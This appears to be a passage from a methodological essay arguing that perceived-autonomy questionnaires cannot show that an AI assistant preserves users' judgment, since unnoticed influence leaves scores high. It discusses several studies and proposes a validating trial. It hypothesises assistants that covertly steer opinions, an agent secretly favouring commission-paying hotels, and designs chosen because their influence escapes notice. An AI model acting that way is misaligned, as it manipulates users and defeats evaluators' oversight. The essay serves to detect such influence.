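A high autonomy score can show that a design preserves judgment only if a design that steered people against their wishes would have scored lower. The score would fall only if users noticed that their view had changed, realised that the AI had changed it, and rated their autonomy lower as a result. Psychological research gives reason to expect failures at the first two steps, because people often misremember their old opinion as matching their new one and can mistake a borrowed argument for their own. Users who miss the influence will sincerely report that they decided freely, and the assistant will score as high as one that had no influence.

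Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of assistants that don't steer their users score above 5.5 out of 7 for autonomy. So do 80% of those that steer users without their noticing, but only 20% of those that steer them openly, because users resent the pressure. By Bayes' rule, a score above 5.5 then quadruples the odds that an assistant doesn't steer users rather than steering them openly, but leaves the odds between no steering and unnoticed steering unchanged.

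This argument requires only that people sometimes miss an AI's influence and that the autonomy score can't show when they do.

The problem gets worse if the team uses the score to choose between designs. Suppose it tries twenty versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest rating. A version can earn a high rating because it influences users very little, or because they don't notice its influence. If the versions differ more in how noticeable their influence is than in how strong it is, the team will probably keep one whose influence is hard to notice, even if nobody wanted that. None of the experiments described so far tested this directly, but a team that selected on general ratings such as trust would have had no reason to reject the tailored investment advice.

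### Reliability and validity

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting its reliability, usually as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the different items. If the items have similar spreads, alpha depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of items, *r*:

*alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Schroder and colleagues, who tested the robot interface, report an alpha of 0.87 for their five autonomy statements, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.57 between them. By the usual standard, an alpha above 0.8 is good.

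A high alpha means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, whatever their reasons. If an assistant has changed a writer's opinion without the writer noticing, all five answers can stay high, and alpha will stay high too. Researchers can also raise alpha by adding statements of the same kind. Ten statements with the same average correlation would give an alpha of 0.93, but the extra five would be no better at detecting an influence that people had missed.

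An experiment with sliding-block puzzles shows how consistent answers can differ from measured results. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people move toy cars out of the way to free a red one. A third had no help. Another third could press a button to have an AI make some moves. For the rest, the AI stepped in whenever they paused longer than a limit they had set beforehand. Participants started each puzzle with $3 and lost a cent per second and five cents for each move the AI made.

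People with an AI rated four statements about its helpfulness, including "The AI helped me solve the puzzle more effectively." The four ratings had an alpha of 0.91. Average agreement was 4.1 out of 7 in the group with the button and 5.0 in the group with automatic help. Yet neither group got reliably further with the puzzles than people working alone, or made reliably more progress per dollar. Both groups with an AI wasted fewer moves, so some people could truthfully agree with the statement. The researchers could also have missed a modest benefit, with only 22 people in each group. The high alpha doesn't help decide between these explanations.

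Reliability also doesn't show that a scale measures something distinct. In the robot study, autonomy ratings correlated at 0.64 with ratings of the interface's usability. Participants may have found the interface more usable because it gave them control, or they may have rated everything highly when they were enjoying themselves. A team that treats the autonomy score as evidence about judgment could partly be measuring how pleasant the system is to use.

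### What the scales detect

To test validity, researchers usually check whether a scale gives different scores to groups that ought to differ, and whether it correlates with related scales. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* describes the first kind of test, using two versions of an AI travel agent. Both were asked to plan a budget trip to London, but one ignored the budget and planned a trip to London, Ontario. This is a sensible minimum test, because a scale that gave both versions the same score would be useless. But anyone who reads the plan can see that it is for the wrong city. A more demanding test would use an agent that plans a trip to the right city but quietly favours hotels that pay it a commission.

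The researchers behind the scale also compared it with existing ratings of trust and of how creepy people find a technology. They expected a misaligned system to make users uneasy, which makes sense when users notice the misalignment, but an agent with a hidden commission might not make anyone uneasy. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) reports similar tests of two scales for cooperation with an AI, in three studies with 409 people. The scores correlated with ratings of trustworthiness, usefulness and warmth. As predicted, people rated human partners highest, an agent that followed fixed rules second and an agent trained by reinforcement learning last. The scales can therefore detect differences in how partners behave toward people, but the studies weren't designed to measure influence on people's opinions and don't show whether the scales would detect it.

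Autonomy ratings respond to visible control in the same way. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) tested three versions of a system that recognises a medicine and records that the user has taken it. With each version, participants took a dose on time, responded to a reminder about a late dose, and picked up the wrong medicine, using placebos or empty containers.

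| Version | What the user could do | Average autonomy rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation required | Check each record before the system saved it | 3.86 |
| Automatic with undo | Reverse a record after the system saved it | 4.01 |
| Fully automatic | Neither, in routine use | 3.14 |

These averages come from the 27 people who answered every autonomy item for all three versions. The first two versions each scored reliably higher than the fully automatic one, but the difference between those two could be due to chance. The result is unsurprising because the items include "I can confirm decisions before they are executed" and "I can undo or override system actions easily," which describe features that the researchers had added or removed. If anything, it is odd that the fully automatic version still scored slightly above the middle of the scale.

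The ratings are useful for deciding how a pillbox should work. Of the 32 people who tried all three versions, 17 preferred automatic recording with undo, 12 preferred to confirm each record and only three preferred full automation, although participants found it the least intrusive. But the system wasn't designed to change anyone's mind about their medicine, so the study can't show whether autonomy ratings would have fallen if it had been.

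A low autonomy rating needn't mean that a design is bad for everyone. Some of the older adults You and Zhou interviewed preferred full automation because poor memory, weak eyesight or shaking hands made repeated confirmation a burden. They could reasonably want a machine to keep the record while they made the decisions that mattered to them.

In the puzzle study, people likewise described control in terms of settings they could see. Some in the button group liked choosing how many moves the AI would make, and some in the automatic group liked deciding when it would step in. Luo and colleagues conclude that people with automatic help didn't report a loss of agency. But their questionnaire had no autonomy scale, and the open questions asked what people liked and disliked about the AI, not whether they felt in charge. The absence of complaints is weak evidence that people felt autonomous, and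 even weaker evidence that the AI didn't influence their thinking.

### An example with two designs

Autonomy ratings could lead a team to the wrong choice, as in this invented example. The team is testing two writing assistants, A and B, on a public policy question. The team randomly assigns each participant's assistant to argue for or against the policy. Afterwards, participants rate the policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and then their own autonomy.

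| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attitude when the AI argues for the policy | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Average attitude when the AI argues against it | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Measured influence (half the difference) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average autonomy rating, out of 7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

If people who write alone average 4.0, A moves its users half a point toward whichever side it favours, and B moves its users a tenth of a point. A therefore has five times as much influence as B, but a team that relied on the autonomy ratings would choose A.

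For example, A might offer suggestions that fit smoothly with whatever the user has just typed. B might ask users to write down their own view before showing them arguments from both sides, which protects their judgment but feels like a chore. A scale that asks whether people could do things their own way would detect their annoyance with B but not A's influence on them.

The team would also miss the problem if it pooled each assistant's users. Half of A's users average 4.5 and the other half 3.5, so their overall average is 4.0, the same as for B's users and people who write alone. The team would see the influence only by comparing the two stances.

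These numbers show that autonomy ratings could favor the design that influences people more, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers need to measure both ratings and influence for real designs.

### Why a weak correlation settles little

One apparent shortcut is to take a single assistant and check whether the users who report more influence are the ones whose views shifted most. If the correlation turns out weak, it is tempting to conclude that people don't know when an AI has influenced them. But random error in either measure weakens a correlation, even when the underlying relationship is strong:

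*Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the reports × reliability of the shifts)*

A reliability of 1 means that a measure has no random error, and 0 means that it is all random error. If the true correlation is 0.6, the reports have a reliability of 0.9, and the shifts have a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.3), or 0.31. A researcher who treated that figure as the true correlation would think that reports and shifts shared only about 10% of their variation, when they actually share 36%.

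A reliability of 0.3 is plausible for a measured shift in opinion. Researchers calculate the shift by subtracting an earlier answer from a later one, so it contains the random error in both. Suppose each answer has a reliability of 0.8 and the two have a correlation of 0.7, because most people's opinions barely move. If the answers are equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.33. A questionnaire that measures opinions well can therefore measure changes in opinion badly. Asking several questions about the same issue at both points would help.

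A researcher who finds a weak correlation can't assume that unreliable measures have weakened a strong one, because a correlation of 0.31 could also come from excellent measures of two loosely related things. Researchers have to estimate the reliability of both measures to tell which explanation is right, and few studies of AI influence report any reliability for the shifts they measure.

Even if autonomy ratings correlated strongly with influence, they might still not identify the better design. Suppose that half of A's users move one point toward the AI's side and the rest don't move, while only a tenth of B's users move a point, so each assistant's measured influence is the same as before. Suppose also that people whose views move rate their autonomy 0.6 points lower than other users of the same assistant. The average ratings can still be 6.1 for A and 5.6 for B if A's users are generally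 happier with their assistant. People with lower ratings are then more likely to have been influenced, both within each group and in the two groups combined, but A still has the higher average rating and influences more people.

### What happened with persuasive messages

Health campaigners have long argued about the same problem. Before running an anti-smoking advertisement, they often show several versions to members of the target audience, ask how persuasive each one is, and choose the highest rated. They hope this perceived effectiveness will predict actual effectiveness, meaning the change in people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

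In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested how often ratings of perceived effectiveness identify the more effective of two messages. He collected 151 comparisons for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual effectiveness. The message rated higher was actually more effective in 58% of cases, which was not reliably better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rankings on perceived and actual effectiveness was −0.05, or practically zero.

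If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 58% figure would run from about 50% to 66%, so the ratings could be anywhere from no better than chance to right about two times in three. Even at the upper end, a campaigner who relied on them would choose the weaker message about a third of the time.

Several researchers replied in the same journal. Joseph Cappella defended the ratings as reliable, valid and efficient. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke argued that the success of real public health campaigns supported using the ratings in planning. Defenders could also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. It found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes across 40 cases, after correcting for measurement error. In longitudinal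 studies of tobacco messages, people who rated the messages as more effective were somewhat more likely to intend to quit and to try quitting.

O'Keefe replied that these correlations compare people, whereas a campaigner has to compare messages. In *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (O'Keefe, 2024), he illustrates the difference with invented scores for 12 people who each read one of three stories. People who felt more absorbed in their story were more persuaded by it, with a correlation of 0.90. But stories with higher average absorption had lower average persuasion. O'Keefe has also pointed out that his own 2018 article mistakenly treated correlations between people as evidence about messages.

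He suggests why ratings might predict what people do even if they don't show which messages are good. Smokers who are already thinking of quitting may find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while committed smokers dismiss it. If more of the first group have quit six months later, ratings and quitting will be correlated even if the advertisement had no effect on anyone. A stable trait such as stubbornness could similarly explain why the agents in the training study persuaded fewer of the people with high autonomy ratings.

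The same mistake occurs in research on design. O'Keefe describes studies in which people who found a health website more interactive also found it more credible, and the researchers advised designers to add interactive features. The advice may be good, but the correlation doesn't support it. Researchers would have to test it by comparing websites that differ in how interactive they are. In the robot study, the correlation between autonomy and usability ratings likewise can't show that a design with more autonomy will be more usable. The version that scored highest for autonomy wasn't reliably more usable than the others, and people found it more demanding than the version that showed the plan without letting them edit it.

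Defenders of the ratings have since cited stronger evidence. *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of anti-vaping advertisements. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), the advertisements that people rated as more persuasive early in the trial made them less susceptible to vaping much later. The ratings statistically accounted for all of this effect.

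A randomized trial gives better evidence than a correlation between people, because it assigns messages to participants at random. But a single trial can show only that ratings and results agreed for the messages it compared. O'Keefe also distinguishes whether one message works better than another from why it does. An analysis of what accounts for an effect addresses the second question, and doesn't show how often ratings would pick the better message from a new pair.

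The dispute matters to Carrella and colleagues because their own results depend on it. In three studies with a total of 1,767 people, they showed political advertisements that matched participants' personalities, some with a pop-up warning about psychological targeting. People rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive than unmatched ones, and the warnings made no meaningful difference to these ratings. If ratings are a good guide to persuasion, the warnings failed. If they aren't, the warnings might have reduced or increased the advertisements' effect on political opinions, and the studies couldn't have detected it.

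Carrella and colleagues add that their scale includes measures of attitude and intention, such as whether people liked the advertisement and would click on its link. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* supports using attitudes and intentions in place of behaviour. It compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. But liking an advertisement is different from agreeing with the party that paid for it.

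That finding is useful for research on AI because most experiments measure what people think, not what they later do. It also shows that a substitute measure can pass the kind of test that ratings of persuasiveness did poorly on. Researchers haven't yet tested perceived-autonomy scales this way. The comparison with advertising is only an analogy, since guessing how persuasive a message is differs from judging how freely one decided. Autonomy ratings could be more accurate, but researchers would have to show it by comparing designs.

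### Two defences of autonomy ratings

Defenders of autonomy scales can reply that feeling autonomous matters in itself. Autonomy is one of the basic needs in self-determination theory, and a system that leaves people feeling pushed around is worse for them even if it never changes their opinions. This is a good reason to measure perceived autonomy, but it doesn't make the score evidence of how much a system influences people's judgments, just as hospitals should ask patients about pain but can't use the answers to rule out high blood pressure.

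A second defence is that people's reports sometimes track how much an AI influenced them, as they did on average when people received visible advice about investments or factual claims. But the researchers asked about perceived influence rather than autonomy, and participants could see both the AI's position and their own earlier answer. The results support asking similar questions in similar conditions, but they don't show that a general autonomy score will detect a slant in a writing assistant.

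Despite these objections, the scales are still useful. They can help a designer choose between two ways of confirming a dose, or find out whether a protective feature annoys people so much that they will switch it off. They can help researchers study why people keep using a product. A sharp drop in the score after an update is also worth investigating, since users have noticed something they dislike, though it may only be a missing button. But a team can't treat a score that stays high as proof that nothing has gone wrong.

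### A trial that could validate a design

To show that a design preserves judgment, a team has to measure how it affects people's judgments. The following trial would be enough to support the claim for a particular kind of task, and separate studies have already used most of its parts.

The team would first record participants' views on several issues, a few weeks before they use any assistant. This avoids relying on memory and makes the later comparisons more precise. But being asked about an issue can change how people respond to arguments about it. O'Keefe lists this effect, called pretest sensitisation, among the problems researchers should bear in mind. The team could mix the relevant questions with unrelated ones, and leave a random group out of the first survey to check whether the survey affected later responses.

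Next, the team would randomly assign people to work alone or with one of several assistant designs, and randomly assign the side each assistant favours. They could then compare the assisted groups with the people who worked alone to see whether the two stances shift judgments equally, and whether using any assistant has other effects, such as making people more certain.

This wouldn't catch an assistant that agrees with each user, because its effects on people with opposing views can cancel out in the averages. To detect those effects, the team would have to compare users with people in the control group who started on the same side, and check whether the users became more extreme or more confident. Some tasks should also have correct answers, so that the team can tell whether users became surer without becoming more accurate.

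The required sample depends on how small an influence the team wants to detect. Suppose attitudes on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between designs A and B in the invented example, the team would need about 110 people for each stance of each design, or 440 in total. To detect a difference a quarter as large, it would need about 7,000 in total. Recording people's views beforehand would roughly halve these numbers if earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7.

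A study can find no reliable influence even when there is some. The team should therefore decide in advance how much influence it would accept, say 0.2 points, and claim success only if the whole confidence interval falls below that. With 110 people for each stance, an estimate of 0.1 for design B would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.3, which extends above the limit. With 450 for each stance, the interval would run from about 0 to just under 0.2, which would be low enough.

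The team would measure everyone's views again a few weeks later, because an influence that lasts matters more than one that fades within a day, although even a brief one could affect a vote or a purchase. The team would need to follow up with people who don't come back, because the comparison could be misleading if one design drove away the users it had annoyed most.

The team would wait until then to tell participants how their assistant had worked, including which side it favoured and that this side had been chosen at random. Everyone would read the best arguments from both sides and could revise their answers. This would include the control group, since people sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again.

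Suppose design A's influence falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after the disclosure. Most of the original shift then depended on something that people rejected or hadn't known, which counts against the design. If the influence stays at 0.5, the team would still have to ask people whether they accept how they came to their views. It could also vary the quality of the arguments to check that people weren't responding to mere exposure.

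The trial would also show whether a questionnaire could replace some of this work in future. Right after the task, a random half of the participants would rate their autonomy and estimate where they would have marked the attitude scale without the AI. Asking only half would let the team check whether the questions change people's later views. The team could compare the ratings with measured influence across designs, including some whose influence is hard to notice.

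Two designs aren't enough for this comparison, because a worthless score would pick the less influential one half of the time. If the team tested six separate pairs of designs and the score picked correctly every time, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a worthless score would do that only 1 time in 64. The score could then serve as a quick check on new designs of the same kind. A team would have to test it again before using it for a different kind of assistant, such as one that people confide in every day for months.
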